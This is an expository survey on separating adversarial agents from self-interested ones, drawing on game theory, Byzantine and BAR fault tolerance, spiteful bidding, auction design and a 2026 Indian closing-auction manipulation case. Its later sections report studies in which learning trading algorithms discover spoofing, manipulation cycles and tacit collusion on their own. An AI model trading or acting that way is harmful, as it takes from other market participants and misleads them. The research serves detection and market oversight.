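# Detecting strategically adversarial behaviour in self-interested multi-agent systems

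## Agents, self-interest and faults: the background

A multi-agent system is a group of decision-makers, human or artificial, whose outcomes depend on one another's actions. Examples include stock markets, file-sharing networks and teams of software agents. In many of these systems, the participants act in their own interest, and all of them know this. Some participants may also want to harm the others, or be willing to do great harm for a trivial gain. They are hard to detect because ordinary competition also harms some participants, so harm alone does not show who they are.

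A dispute in the Indian stock market shows the problem. In August 2026 the exchanges introduced a closing auction, a ten-minute window in which buy and sell orders set each share's closing price. Those prices fix the closing level of the Sensex, a share index, and on certain days, including 13 August, that level decides what expiring options on the index are worth. According to IANS's *SEBI flags alleged manipulation in first Closing Auction Session order* (2026), the market regulator, SEBI, alleges that Copthall Mauritius Investment placed buy orders across the index's shares that day at 3 per cent above the reference price, the most the rules allowed. The index jumped 362 points in about two seconds, and Copthall accounted for 99.91 per cent of the value of the buy orders in that burst. Two more spikes followed, and at 3:26:21 pm, with the auction still running, Copthall cancelled its latest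 orders. It held options that gained from a higher index, and SEBI put its wrongful gain at about 29.6 million rupees.

SEBI reads this as an attack on the closing price. Copthall, a unit of JPMorgan Chase, will probably argue that the issue was technical and not manipulative, according to Business Standard's *JPMorgan India unit to argue that any regulatory breach was technical* (2026). A third explanation is ordinary competition, since a buyer who badly wants the shares would also bid the maximum. Deepak Shenoy, who runs the investment firm CapitalMind, asked in Business Today's *CAS manipulation case* (2026) whether orders at extreme but permitted prices can prove manipulation by themselves. Kochuveedan's *Sebi lifts ban on JPMorgan unit, Mansi in CAS manipulation charges* (2026) reports that by 9 September SEBI had apparently lifted its trading ban on Copthall after the firm deposited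 the disputed sum, but the investigation continued.

Showing that Copthall acted for profit would not settle the matter. The manipulator in SEBI's account wanted money, and so would an honest buyer.

### Terms from game theory

Game theory is the mathematics of situations in which each agent's result depends on what the others do. Shneidman and Parkes (2003) give an example in *Rationality and Self-Interest in Peer to Peer Networks*. An auctioneer on a peer-to-peer network, where the participants' own computers pass messages along, announces a sale to three neighbours and asks them to spread the word. The auctioneer gets exactly three bids, because the neighbours all wanted to win and so told no one else.

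In a smaller version with invented numbers, a seller has an item that is worth nothing to the seller. Ana values it at 60, Ben at 50 and Cleo at 100, but Cleo can hear of the sale only through Ana. The seller holds a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder can do no better than to bid what the item is worth to them.

- Utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome, including the future gains it expects from it. If Ana wins and pays 50, her utility is 10.
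- Social welfare is the sum of all agents' utilities. If Cleo hears of the sale, she wins and pays 60; she gains 40, the seller gains 60, and social welfare is 100. If she never hears of it, Ana wins and pays 50, and social welfare is 10 plus 50, or 60.
- A best response is the action that gives an agent the most utility, given what the others do. Ana's is to keep quiet, which earns her 10 where passing on the news would earn her nothing.
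- An equilibrium (in full, a Nash equilibrium) is a set of choices in which everyone is already playing a best response, so that nobody gains by changing alone. Ana keeping quiet while all who know of the sale bid honestly is an equilibrium.
- Private information is whatever one agent knows and others do not. The seller knows none of the three valuations, and may not know that Cleo exists.

Ana's silence earns her 10 and costs Cleo and the seller 50 between them. The seller sees only two bids, and would see the same two whether Ana's computer had crashed, she had forgotten, she wanted less competition, or she disliked the seller and would have kept quiet even at a loss.

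An agent's utility need not be money, which makes it even harder for an outsider to guess. SETI@home used volunteers' computers for scientific calculation, and Shneidman and Parkes mention that some volunteers altered their software to appear to do more work than it did because they cared about their rank on a public leader board. An observer who assumed that volunteers wanted only to help the science would have mistaken these volunteers for saboteurs or thought their machines were broken. In *Adversarial Behavior in Multi-Agent Systems*, Rehák, Pěchouček and Tožička conclude more generally that because utilities are private and agents often move at the same time, an agent may be unable to foresee how its action will affect the others, and agents who suffer a common loss may not agree on who caused it.

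### Obedient, faulty and selfish participants

People who design networks and markets have mostly dealt with misbehaviour by making assumptions about it and then proving that their designs work under those assumptions.

The mildest assumption is obedience, meaning that every participant runs the prescribed procedure, or protocol, as written. A designer who assumes obedience only has to show that the protocol works when everyone follows it. Many real systems rely on little more than this assumption, and Shneidman and Parkes suggest that some of them survive because enough users install the standard program and don't modify it.

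A faulty machine may stop, or it may lose some of its messages. In the worst kind of fault, called Byzantine, the machine may do anything, including sending conflicting messages to different recipients. The term comes from a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, *The Byzantine Generals Problem*. In the problem, a commanding general sends several lieutenants an order to attack or retreat, and the lieutenants then tell one another what they heard. Some of these officers, perhaps including the commander, are traitors. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

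With one commander, two lieutenants and one traitor, no procedure can guarantee this. Suppose Lieutenant 1 receives "attack" from the commander, while Lieutenant 2 reports having received "retreat". Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and Lieutenant 1 has the same evidence in both cases. Lamport and colleagues build on this to prove that coping with m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 generals, so more than two-thirds must be loyal. This limit no longer applies if officers can sign their messages with unforgeable signatures.

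A fourth general makes agreement possible because each lieutenant can now take the majority of three reports: the order he received and the orders his two colleagues say they received. The majority doesn't identify the traitor, since a lieutenant who holds "attack", "attack" and a colleague's "retreat" cannot tell whether the colleague lied or the commander sent that colleague a different order. The loyal lieutenants agree in both cases. The main strength of the Byzantine assumption is that a designer can guarantee agreement whatever a traitor does, whether from stupidity or malice, without anyone working out who misbehaved or why.

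The guarantee holds only while the share of faulty participants stays below a fixed limit, and selfishness can easily push it above that limit. Shneidman and Parkes cite a study of the file-sharing network Gnutella in which about 70 per cent of participants appeared to take files without contributing their share. If a designer counts them all as faulty, the system lacks the required two-thirds majority of non-faulty participants even without an attacker.

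Mechanism design, by contrast, assumes that participants are rational, meaning that each picks whatever maximises its own expected utility, and looks for rules under which these selfish choices produce a good result. The standard success is the second-price auction, where the designer can prove that honest bidding is every bidder's best strategy. The proof holds however many bidders are selfish.

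This proof covers only agents who want what the designer assumes they want. Shneidman and Parkes set aside a class of "irrational" participants, who act strategically but not in the way the designer modelled. Some lack the computing power to find their best strategy. Others are anti-social and prefer to hurt their neighbours even when doing so also harms them. For example, incentives designed for bidders who want the item may not restrain a bidder whose aim is to make a rival lose.

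### The BAR model

Each tradition therefore leaves a gap where the other is strong. Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005), in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, tried to close both gaps at once. Their test case was a backup service in which, for example, students in a dormitory store copies of one another's files. Everyone would like the storage without the chore of providing it, and some of the machines will be broken or compromised. The name BAR stands for the three kinds of participant in the model:

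- Byzantine participants may depart from the protocol in any way and for any reason.
- Altruistic participants follow the protocol exactly, even when departing from it would pay.
- Rational participants maximise a known utility function, and depart from the protocol only if they gain by it.

The designer first proves that the protocol works if every non-Byzantine participant follows it, and then that following it is in every rational participant's interest. For the second step, Aiyer and colleagues check, for each message in the protocol, that nobody gains by withholding it, altering it, sending it early or late, or adding extra messages. All the non-Byzantine participants may be selfish rather than altruistic, provided that at most (n − 2)/3 of the n participants are Byzantine. Tolerating three Byzantine machines thus takes eleven machines, one more than in the generals' problem, because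 the others may be selfish. Participants take turns to propose an action to the group. A participant whose proposal is running late has an incentive to force it through, so the protocol bars that participant from helping to finish the round.

Much of the engineering deals with behaviour that nobody can prove wrong. If a machine signs a promise to store a file and later returns the wrong data under its signature, the two messages together prove the fault. A failure to answer is harder to prove, because a third party cannot tell whether the accused machine ignored the request or the accuser invented the complaint. Aiyer and colleagues call this a case of "he said/she said". Misconduct is even harder to prove when the protocol permits more than one reply. A selfish machine that ought to forward a command could save bandwidth by falsely reporting that it timed out waiting for one, and such reports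 are sometimes true. Aiyer and colleagues pad the timeout report until it is at least as long as the longest possible command, so that a false report saves no bandwidth.

The padding deters a machine set up to save bandwidth, but not one set up to make the service fail, which can send the same timeout report at the same moments. The BAR model puts the second machine in its Byzantine class, which expressly includes participants who pursue an unknown utility function, such as one that assigns value to harming the system or its users. The class also includes crashed disks and badly configured software. Rational participants who collude belong to it too, because the proof covers only selfish agents acting alone. An agent classed as Byzantine in this model may therefore be faulty or purely selfish rather than hostile.

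The labels are also premises of the proof. The designer assumes a certain number of participants of each kind and shows that the service keeps working, so the protocol does not need to identify which participant is which. Martin and Jung (2018) argue in *Rationality-proof consensus* that blockchains should tolerate both selfish and malicious users, and their design likewise begins with a clear definition of the rational users' utility function. An observer of a real market, however, does not know the participants' utility functions and has to infer them from conduct.

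None of these assumptions alone distinguishes a selfish agent from a hostile one. Obedience rules out both, the Byzantine assumption treats them alike, and pure rationality leaves out the hostile agent. The BAR model defines them separately, but its protections cover both together. That may be all a designer needs if the assumed limits on agent numbers hold. The distinction matters when nobody can guarantee those limits or when someone has to choose a remedy. Better incentives can reform a selfish agent, but a hostile one may have to be excluded.

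### What a detector takes in and puts out

From here on, a detector is any procedure that takes a record of agents' conduct and returns a judgement about which of them are adversarial. The record can hold four kinds of material. Actions are what the agents did, such as Copthall's orders and the second at which it cancelled them. Messages are what the agents told one another. Payoffs are what each agent gained or lost, which an observer often has to estimate because utilities are private. Internals are the agent's own workings, such as a program's source code or a neural network's activations (the numbers computed inside the network as it processes its input). Few observers have all four. SEBI's published case against Copthall relies on actions and an estimate of payoffs.

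The output is usually a score, with a higher number meaning more suspicion. Whoever runs the detector picks a threshold, and the detector flags every agent whose score passes it. Three fractions describe how good the flags are:

- The false alarm rate is the share of innocent agents that the detector flags.
- Recall is the share of adversarial agents that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged agents that really are adversarial.

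Suppose 20 of 100 agents are adversarial, and a detector flags 15 of them along with 4 of the 80 innocent ones. Its recall is 15 out of 20, or 75 per cent. Its false alarm rate is 4 out of 80, or 5 per cent, and its precision is 15 out of 19, about 79 per cent. Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so neither recall nor the false alarm rate can fall. Precision also depends on how common adversaries are, so the same detector would have lower precision in a group with fewer of them.

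Computing any of these figures requires knowing which agents were adversarial. Researchers know this when they plant the adversaries in an experiment, but in a live system it may take years to find out, if anyone ever does. For example, SEBI has flagged Copthall, but until the investigation ends nobody can say whether that flag was a hit or a false alarm.

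## What makes a self-interested action adversarial

Counting a detector's hits and false alarms requires a definition of "adversarial". Multi-agent systems researchers already had several incompatible definitions when Rehák and colleagues proposed theirs in 2005. One defined adversaries as agents with opposite goals, which fits a board game better than a market, where rivals compete over prices but all want the exchange to stay open. Another covered only agents whose goals no utility function can describe, which makes every adversary irrational by definition.

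Rehák and colleagues started instead from studies of war and crime. The political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states ever fight, since fighting uses up part of what they are fighting over. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 20 in the fighting whoever won. Each expects 50 − 20 = 30 from fighting, so both would prefer any division that gives each more than 30. The economist Gary Becker similarly described crime as an act from which the criminal gains less than society loses. He also counted law enforcement as part of society's loss. Rehák and colleagues apply this to agents, because monitoring takes computing power and other resources, which a designer has to weigh against the harm that monitoring prevents.

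### The definitions

The model is a game in which every agent chooses one action at the same time. Let U(*a*) be the utility that the acting agent gets from action *a*, and W(*a*) the social welfare that results, given what the others do. Then *a* is

- cooperative if no available action gives a higher W;
- self-interested if no available action gives a higher U;
- competitive if it gives the highest U among the actions that do not reduce social welfare;
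- adversarial if the agent had some alternative *b* for which W(*a*) ≪ W(*b*) and U(*a*) ≲ U(*b*).

The sign ≪ means "far below", and ≲ means "below, or at most slightly above". An action is therefore adversarial if it greatly damages social welfare compared with something else the agent could have done, and gains the agent little or nothing. It is rationally adversarial if it is also self-interested, and irrationally adversarial if it is not. An agent that had no alternative did not act adversarially, however much damage it caused.

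Four options with invented numbers show how the definitions work.

| Option | Acting agent gets | The others get | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| y | 10.5 | 20 | 30.5 |
| z | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| w | 25 | 15 | 40 |

Suppose first that the agent can choose x, y or z. Option x is cooperative. Option y is self-interested because it gives the agent its highest possible payoff, 10.5. It is also rationally adversarial, because compared with x it lowers social welfare by 19.5 and gains the agent 0.5. Option z is irrationally adversarial, because it lowers social welfare by 34 and leaves the agent 4 worse off than x would.

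Now suppose the agent can choose only x or w. Option w lowers the others' utility by 25, more than y did. But the agent gains 15, more than doubling its own utility, so w is harmful but merely self-interested.

Actions y and w also differ in how much the others would have to pay the agent to choose x instead. For y, the payment would have to exceed 0.5, and the others would gain 20 from the change. For w, it would have to exceed 15. Rehák and colleagues point out that where agents can bargain and make such payments, a rationally adversarial action is not Pareto optimal, meaning that another outcome would make somebody better off and nobody worse off. This is equally true of w, so the size of the required payment distinguishes the adversarial agent from the selfish one, but inefficiency does not.

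Pechoucek (2005) revised the model in several ways in *Advanced Agent Methods in an Adversarial Environment*, a project report for the US Air Force. He gave the competitive action a baseline, the social welfare that would result if the agent did nothing or were absent. If the baseline is 45, x is competitive because it raises the total to 50, even though it takes 5 from the others. Option w is not competitive because it lowers the total to 40.

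Pechoucek also added a second version of the adversarial test, in which the loss of social welfare must far exceed the actor's gain: W(*b*) − W(*a*) ≫ U(*a*) − U(*b*). He presents it as nearly the same definition, but the two can give different results. Suppose an agent could have had 10 while the others had 1,000, and instead takes 60 and leaves them 100. Its gain of 50 is not small, so the action is only self-interested under the original definition. Social welfare falls by 850, seventeen times the gain, so the action is adversarial under the newer one. The newer version is closer to Becker's idea of crime, since a crime may pay very well. Under the original, oddly, an agent can lose the label by gaining more from the same damage. From here on, "adversarial" keeps its original meaning, but the choice of version can change how an action is classified when the harm is profitable.

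Pechoucek also corrected a claim by Rehák and colleagues that any fall in social welfare proves that somebody behaved adversarially, limiting it to unnecessary falls. Option w is a counterexample even to this weaker claim. The fall it causes is unnecessary, since the agent could have chosen x, yet w is not adversarial. The proof misses such cases because it considers only cooperative, competitive and adversarial actions, and w is none of these. A detector therefore cannot infer from a fall in social welfare that an adversary is present.

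### How rational adversaries differ from saboteurs

Option z is sabotage in the ordinary sense, because the agent accepts a lower payoff to do harm. It receives 6 when it could have received 10.5, so its regret is 4.5. An observer who knows the agent's payoffs can calculate this regret without measuring the effects on other agents. The regret for option y is zero.

Rehák and colleagues conclude that irrationally adversarial agents may be easy to identify, but rationally adversarial ones much harder, especially if all the agents are self-interested. They did not test this experimentally, but most of it follows from the definitions. A purely selfish agent would also choose y, so a rationally adversarial agent that chooses y will always pass a test that checks only whether it served its own interest. To object to y, an observer has to know that x was available and how the other agents would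 have fared under it.

Pechoucek's example of two drones on a collision course illustrates the difficulty. Drone A is smaller and can turn more easily than drone B. If A is self-interested, it would most like B to turn, then both to turn, then to turn alone, and it would like a collision least. If A is adversarial, it would also most like B to turn, but it would rather risk a collision than give way. Whenever B turns first, A's behaviour looks the same in either case. The difference shows only if B holds its course, so B has to risk a collision to find out which kind of drone A is.

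An action that looks like sabotage may be classified differently over a longer period, because utility includes expected future gains. Rehák and colleagues mention agents that harm others now to gain relative power later. Suppose that an agent chooses z for two rounds, which drives a rival out, and then earns 14 a round instead of the 10.5 it would earn from y. Those first two rounds look the same however long the game lasts, but their classification depends on when it ends. If it ends after four rounds, the agent has earned 40 instead of the 42 it would have earned by always choosing y, so choosing z was sabotage. If it ends after five, the agent is 1.5 ahead, and choosing z was rationally adversarial, provided the damage to the others was great. After fifty rounds, the agent is 159 ahead, which is hard to call little, so choosing z was merely self-interested.

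The missing profit may also lie in another market. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) simulates a market whose prices feed a benchmark, a published figure that determines the value of other contracts. The manipulator's gains from trading in the market fell, while its gains from the benchmark rose significantly. Someone who watched only the market would have seen the trader reducing its own profit.

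Rehák and colleagues note that an agent may temporarily accept a worse position to move the whole system to a better one, and that other agents may mistake this for hostility if they do not see the long-term benefit.

### Problems with the definitions

The definitions give no numbers for ≪ and ≲. If y's payoff were 12 instead of 10.5, the agent would gain 2, a fifth of its payoff from x, and observers could reasonably disagree about whether that gain is small. *Towards formal model of adversarial action in multi-agent systems* (2006), a later paper from the same group, calls detecting and preventing adversarial actions "severely domain dependent" and acknowledges important drawbacks in the model. In practice, someone has to set the thresholds separately for each system.

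Adding up utilities raises a deeper problem, because an agent's choices show how it weighs one outcome against another, but not how large its utilities are compared with other agents'. Multiplying the acting agent's utilities by 100 would not change its behaviour. But y would then give it 1,050 and the others 20, a total of 1,070, while x would total only 1,040, so the rationally adversarial action would become the cooperative one. *Modelling conflict social choice theory and social welfare theory* (2004) treats the sum as one of several possible measures of welfare, and gives each person's utility a weight in it. Someone has to choose those weights because they can't be inferred from the agents' behaviour.

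Money offers a common unit, but a payment from one agent to another leaves the total unchanged, and Rehák and colleagues regard a pure change in distribution as competitive. If SEBI is right about Copthall, the firm's gain came from whoever held the other side of its options, and these definitions would not count that transfer as adversarial. Calling the firm's conduct adversarial would require evidence of further damage, for example to people who relied on a false closing price. Much of what people call theft or fraud is also mostly transfer, which the definitions don't capture because they measure waste.

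Measured social welfare also depends on whom the observer counts. Shearer and Rauterberg found that manipulation increased the combined gains of all the traders in their market, including gains from the benchmark. But trading itself became less productive, and under natural assumptions, outsiders with opposing stakes in the benchmark lost. An observer who counted only the traders would conclude that manipulation had raised social welfare.

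Finally, Rehák and colleagues call an agent adversarial if it has ever performed an adversarial action, even by mistake. This rule is very harsh on agents with long records. If an innocent agent has a 1 per cent chance of such a mistake in each round, about 63 per cent of innocent agents will have made one after 100 rounds. Rehák and colleagues suggest limiting the rule to a period of time or to harm against a particular group, and a detector would probably need a limit like this. The rule is too lenient in another respect, because it does not count an action that merely makes a later adversarial action inevitable. An agent could first commit itself irrevocably to a harmful course and then claim that it had no alternative.

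### Hostility as a preference

A rival approach looks for hostility in what an agent wants. In its simplest form, the agent chooses whatever maximises

own payoff + λ × (sum of the others' payoffs).

The weight λ measures how much the agent cares about the others. At λ = 0 it is purely selfish, and at λ = 1 it maximises the total, as a cooperative agent would. A negative λ makes it spiteful. With λ = −0.5, for example, it will give up 1 whenever this makes the others lose more than 2.

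Several researchers sort agents along these lines. Braynov (2004), in *Coalitions of malicious intelligent agents*, distinguishes benevolent, selfish and malevolent types, and Tembine (2018), in *Non-Asymptotic Mean-Field Games*, analyses auctions whose bidders may be self-interested, malicious or spiteful. Damer and Gini, in *Cooperation without exploitation between self-interested agents*, use a similar quantity, called attitude, to judge whether an opponent is willing to cooperate. Because an agent may treat different agents differently, *Utility-based Model for Classifying Adversarial Behaviour in Multi-Agent Systems* (2008) classifies an agent's behaviour with respect to other agents in the system. The formula would then need a separate λ for each of them, so that an agent could be hostile to one rival and indifferent to everyone else.

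Applying the formula to the earlier example shows that a single choice reveals little about an agent's λ. An agent choosing among x, y and z will pick y if its λ is between −0.45 and 0.025, a range that includes both a purely selfish agent and a fairly spiteful one. Choosing y does rule out all but very slight goodwill, since an agent that gave the others' payoffs even a thirtieth of the weight of its own would have picked x. The agent switches to z, giving up some of its own payoff to harm the others, only if its λ is below −0.45. In the choice between x and w, an agent will take w with any λ below 0.6, so even a fairly considerate agent might do so.

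The two approaches conflict if U in the definitions of Rehák and colleagues includes spite. For an agent with λ = −1, x is worth −30 and z is worth −4 once its pleasure in the others' losses is counted. Option z is then self-interested, and its gain of 26 over x is too large for z to count as adversarial. The more an agent enjoyed doing harm, the harder it would be to call the harm adversarial. The definitions therefore make sense only if U excludes this pleasure, so an irrationally adversarial agent is one whose action leaves it worse off, not counting any satisfaction it takes in the damage.

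A detector can use the spite weight to predict what an agent will do in a new situation, which it can't do from a verdict on a single action. But a spiteful agent may never get an opportunity to do damage, and an agent with no spite can choose y repeatedly.

### Harm that nobody intended

Rehák and colleagues call an adversarial action intentional if the agent knows, given what it expects the others to do, that it had the kind of alternative the definition describes. In Pechoucek's version, the agent believes that the action is adversarial and carries it out anyway. Intent in this sense requires the agent to know of the harm, but not to want it. A selfish agent that knows how much y harms the others and chooses it for the extra 0.5 is intentionally adversarial even though its λ is zero.

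Trading algorithms have shown that an agent can harm others without knowing it or wanting to. In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2023) studied spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one plans to cancel. He first put a hand-written spoofing program into a simulated stock market and trained a second program to recognise its sequences of orders. He then replaced the spoofer with a learning agent whose only goal was profit. The agent discovered on its own that spoofing was the best strategy.

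Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2023), in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, derived a similar result mathematically. Their trader is a market maker, which earns money by standing ready to both buy and sell. Its algorithm maximises expected wealth, with a penalty for holding too much stock, and none of its available actions is labelled as spoofing. Each order is innocuous alone, but the sequence can be manipulative. Cartea and colleagues derive conditions under which the best strategy includes spoofing, so any algorithm that finds that strategy will spoof. These conditions held in every Nasdaq stock they examined, for some range of tolerance for holding stock. They distinguish this from misbehaviour caused by a failure to optimise, since here the algorithm is pursuing the objective its owner set.

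Other forms of manipulation emerge in the same way. In *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets*, Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026) placed one large investor among 20,000 simulated small traders who follow price trends. They rewarded it only for the value of its portfolio after 2,000 trading days. It learned to buy for about 26 days, then buy and sell simultaneously for about 38 days, which pushed the price up, and then sell over about 130 days before starting again. Its average return over 20 runs was 37.7 per cent. Zhou and colleagues had built the market so that simultaneous buying and selling raises the price, but the trained investor still ran its cycles, and earned slightly more, when they switched that effect off.

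How freely an algorithm "discovers" manipulation depends on the set-up. In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) required their learning agent to start and finish with no shares, in a market whose price had no trend of its own. The agent could expect a profit only by moving the price with its own trades, so manipulation was the only profitable strategy it could learn. It found profitable strategies from limited data when prices were moderately volatile, but at high volatility neither it nor a conventional statistical method could do so.

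A trading algorithm can harm other traders whether or not its owner intends it to. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) concludes from several studies that spoofing by trading agents, whether intentional or not, makes markets less efficient and correct prices harder to discover. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that learning algorithms with private information have also colluded without agreement, communication or intent, sustaining inflated profits by under-reacting to that information.

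These algorithms are built with a spite weight of zero, so an observer looking for malice will find nothing wrong with them. Under Rehák and colleagues' definitions, the algorithms' manipulation is self-interested, and it is also adversarial if an honest strategy would have earned nearly as much and done far less damage. Byrd's last experiment suggests that honest alternatives can at least be profitable. When he used his spoofing recogniser to alter the agent's rewards, the agent stopped spoofing and still made money, though less than it would have made by spoofing.

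If detection is meant to protect other participants, effect is a better target than intent, because they lose as much to an indifferent algorithm as to a malicious one. Intent matters more for deciding how to respond. Byrd could correct his agent by changing its rewards because it was only maximising profit, but an owner who wanted the manipulation would change them back. Tsaknaki and colleagues note that market rules have traditionally relied on human intent. Such an owner could exploit this by training an ordinary profit-maximising algorithm, letting it find the manipulation, and truthfully saying that nobody had told it to manipulate. Cartea and colleagues derived conditions that would weaken this defence, because a firm can check them against order-book data before letting the algorithm trade.

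## How harmful conduct can pass for ordinary self-interest

An agent that means to harm others needs an innocent explanation for its conduct that observers cannot disprove. The simplest such explanations arise in auctions, because a sensible bid depends on what the item is worth to the bidder, and usually only the bidder knows that.

### Bids above the bidder's true value

Suppose Dan and Eva bid for an item in a second-price auction. Dan values it at 60 and Eva at 100. If both bid honestly, Eva wins, pays 60 and makes a profit of 40. If Dan bids 95 instead, Eva still wins, but she pays 95 and makes only 5. Dan earns nothing in either case.

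An observer sees bids of 95 and 100. A selfish bidder can do no better than to bid honestly, so the obvious explanation for Dan's bid of 95 is that the item is worth that much to him. The observer could have explained a bid of 70 or 99 the same way, because any bid is honest if it matches what the item is worth to the bidder. The observer therefore cannot tell from a single bid that Dan is bidding dishonestly without other evidence of what the item is worth to him.

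Dan's bid of 95 is risky. If Eva had valued the item at 90 and bid 90, he would have won and paid 90 for something worth 60 to him, a loss of 30. Even then, his bid would have looked innocent, since a buyer who valued the item at 95 would have made a profit of 5. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how spiteful Dan is. Suppose he gives Eva's profit a weight of −0.5 and does not care about the seller's. Counting both his own profit and the weighted change in Eva's, bidding 95 instead of 60 leaves him 17.5 better off if Eva values the item at 100 and 15 worse off if she values it at 90. If those are the only two possibilities, he will bid 95 when he thinks there is more than about a 46 per cent chance that she values it at 100.

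Dan's successful bid does not count as adversarial because it is a pure transfer, in which the extra 35 that Eva pays goes to the seller. The failed gamble wastes 30 in value, because the item goes to Dan, who values it at 60, instead of to Eva, who values it at 90.

In *Bayesian Auctions with Friends and Foes*, Chen and Kempe (2012) worked out how people bid when all of them are spiteful. In their model, a losing bidder's utility is a fixed multiple of the winner's profit, and the multiple is negative if the winner is an enemy. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 100 and everyone's multiple is −0.5, the equilibrium bid is 25 plus three-quarters of the bidder's value, so someone who values the item at 60 bids 70. Nobody bids below 25. Over many auctions, an observer who knew the true spread of values would notice that the low bids were missing, but one who didn't know it would conclude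 that the item was worth at least 25 to everybody.

A bid like Dan's need not be spiteful. *Spiteful Bidding in Sealed-Bid Auctions*, by Brandt, Sandholm and Shoham, analyses bidders who maximise a weighted average of their own profit and their competitors' losses. The paper gives two reasons why bidders might do this. They may be inherently spiteful, or they may be in a closed market, where a competitor's loss will probably bring them future gains. If Dan and Eva will compete for the same customers next year, Dan may bid 95 purely to maximise his long-run profit.

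Knowing how much an item is worth to a bidder doesn't reveal the bidder's motive either. In laboratory auctions the experimenters assign these values, so they can see when people bid too high, and people often do. *Learning and the possibility of losing own money reduce overbidding* lists several explanations from earlier research: people may enjoy winning, they may be spiteful, or they may wrongly believe that a higher bid improves their chances at little cost. In some kinds of auction, a dislike of risk can also explain high bids. *Spite vs. risk* compared spite and dislike of risk in an auction where the losers also pay, because the two motives lead to different bids there. It found spite the more convincing explanation. Observers of a real market can rarely choose its rules to separate motives in this way.

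### Harm that costs nothing

Dan's gamble becomes safe if he learns Eva's bid before making his own. *Auctions and Leaks* (Fischer, Güth and colleagues, 2017) studies auctions with such leaks. Once Dan knows that Eva has bid 100, he cannot win without losing money, and every losing bid earns him 0. He can bid 60, which is honest; just under 100, which gives almost all of Eva's profit to the seller; or 0, which gives Eva the item free and leaves the seller with nothing. Each of these bids is a best response with zero regret.

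When Fischer and colleagues put students in Dan's position, 53 per cent mostly bid honestly, 27 per cent mostly bid spitefully and 20 per cent mostly favoured the other bidder. Fewer than a third made the same kind of bid every time, so even someone who interpreted one bid correctly could not reliably predict the next.

People who expect spite protect themselves, and this can turn a transfer of money into a loss of welfare. If Eva knows that Dan will see her bid and push the price up to it, she will in effect pay her full bid if she wins. In the model of Fischer and colleagues, with values spread evenly from zero, she then bids only half of what the item is worth to her. She sometimes loses to a rival who values it less, and on average this reduces social welfare by about 6 per cent of what the auction could have produced.

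In *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness*, Kimbrough and Reiss (2012) tested how much people choose to harm others when it costs them nothing. Each participant bid against two others in 16 auctions. All three placed an initial bid, learned the highest initial bid, and could then raise their own. Losers could afterwards buy an identical item at a fixed price low enough to leave a profit, so they had less reason to compete for the auctioned one. Raising a losing bid without passing the highest one could do nothing except make the winner pay more. The winner never learned the second-highest initial bid, so they could not tell whether the final price came from honest competition or from spite.

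Kimbrough and Reiss scored each losing bid from 0, for no increase, to 1, for the largest increase that could not win. Nearly 70 per cent of the scores were 0 or 1. Five participants did the maximum harm at every opportunity, and six never did any. Spitefulness increased as the experiment went on, but the amount of money at stake for the victim had no measurable effect on it. The experimenters could detect this behaviour because they recorded both the initial and final bids. An ordinary sealed-bid auction records only the final bid, which someone who valued the item more might have made honestly.

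Sales of radio spectrum to telephone companies may have offered similar opportunities. *Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents* (Aradhye, Lagziel and Solan, 2025) describes Israel's 5G auction of August 2020, in which the Cellcom group paid 30 per cent more than the Pelephone group for an inferior package. Cellcom's chief executive publicly accused the other bidders of choosing to hurt the company. Cellcom also argued in court that the auction's design allowed spiteful bidding, but it lost. In Switzerland in 2012, Sunrise paid 34 per cent more than Swisscom for an inferior package. In both cases, the rivals may have bid as they did because they wanted more spectrum. But some spectrum auctions end with an extra round in which a bidder can already be certain of its package. If the auction has already allocated all the spectrum, that bidder's further bids can only raise what the others pay.

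#### Auctions without free harm

Aradhye and colleagues looked for auction rules that leave no room for such bids. They call a set of bids a spite-free Nash equilibrium if no bidder, by changing only their own bid, could

- increase their own payoff, or
- keep their own payoff the same while reducing somebody else's and increasing nobody's.

An ordinary Nash equilibrium only has to meet the first condition. The second allows for bidders who put their own profit first and use harm to others only as a tie-breaker. Unlike a bidder with a spite weight of −0.5, they would never give up money to hurt a rival. Aradhye and colleagues consider this realistic for companies, because shareholders are usually unwilling to take a loss just to inflict a larger one on a competitor.

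Honest bidding in a second-price auction fails the second condition. If Dan's honest bid is 60 and Eva's is 100, Dan could raise his bid to 99 at no cost to himself and reduce Eva's profit from 40 to 1. Aradhye and colleagues show that the problem disappears only if the losers' bids cannot affect the winner's price. Their solution is a threshold mechanism, in which the seller approaches the bidders in a fixed order and offers each the item at a price set in advance, until one accepts. They prove that, for a single item, only this kind of rule both makes honest bidding a spite-free equilibrium and ensures that honest bidders never lose money.

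This protection can reduce social welfare. If the seller offers the item to Dan first at a price of 50, he buys it and Eva never gets an offer, so social welfare is 60 instead of 100. Aradhye and colleagues also prove that if such a rule must treat all bidders alike, or must always favour the highest bidder, it can never sell the item to anyone.

Sellers may do better than this suggests. Suppose two bidders' values are spread evenly between 0 and 100. The seller does best by offering the item to the first bidder at 62.5 and, if refused, to the second at 50. Expected revenue is then about 39, compared with 33 from honest bidding in a plain second-price auction, but the item stays unsold 31 per cent of the time. The loss of efficiency shrinks towards zero as the number of similar bidders grows. But Aradhye and colleagues have no general solution for sales of several different items, so their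 result does not cover many of the spectrum auctions that prompted it.

### Orders placed to be seen

Dan's bid misleads the observer about his value, but it would hurt Eva even if she knew the truth. Spoofing in a financial market, by contrast, works only if it misleads the victims. Most exchanges publish an order book, a list of unfilled offers to buy and sell. Many traders use it to judge where the price is going. A spoofer who wants to sell at a high price places large buy orders just below the best current bid, where they are visible but unlikely to be filled. Other traders see what looks like strong demand and raise their prices. The spoofer then sells to one of them and cancels the buy orders.

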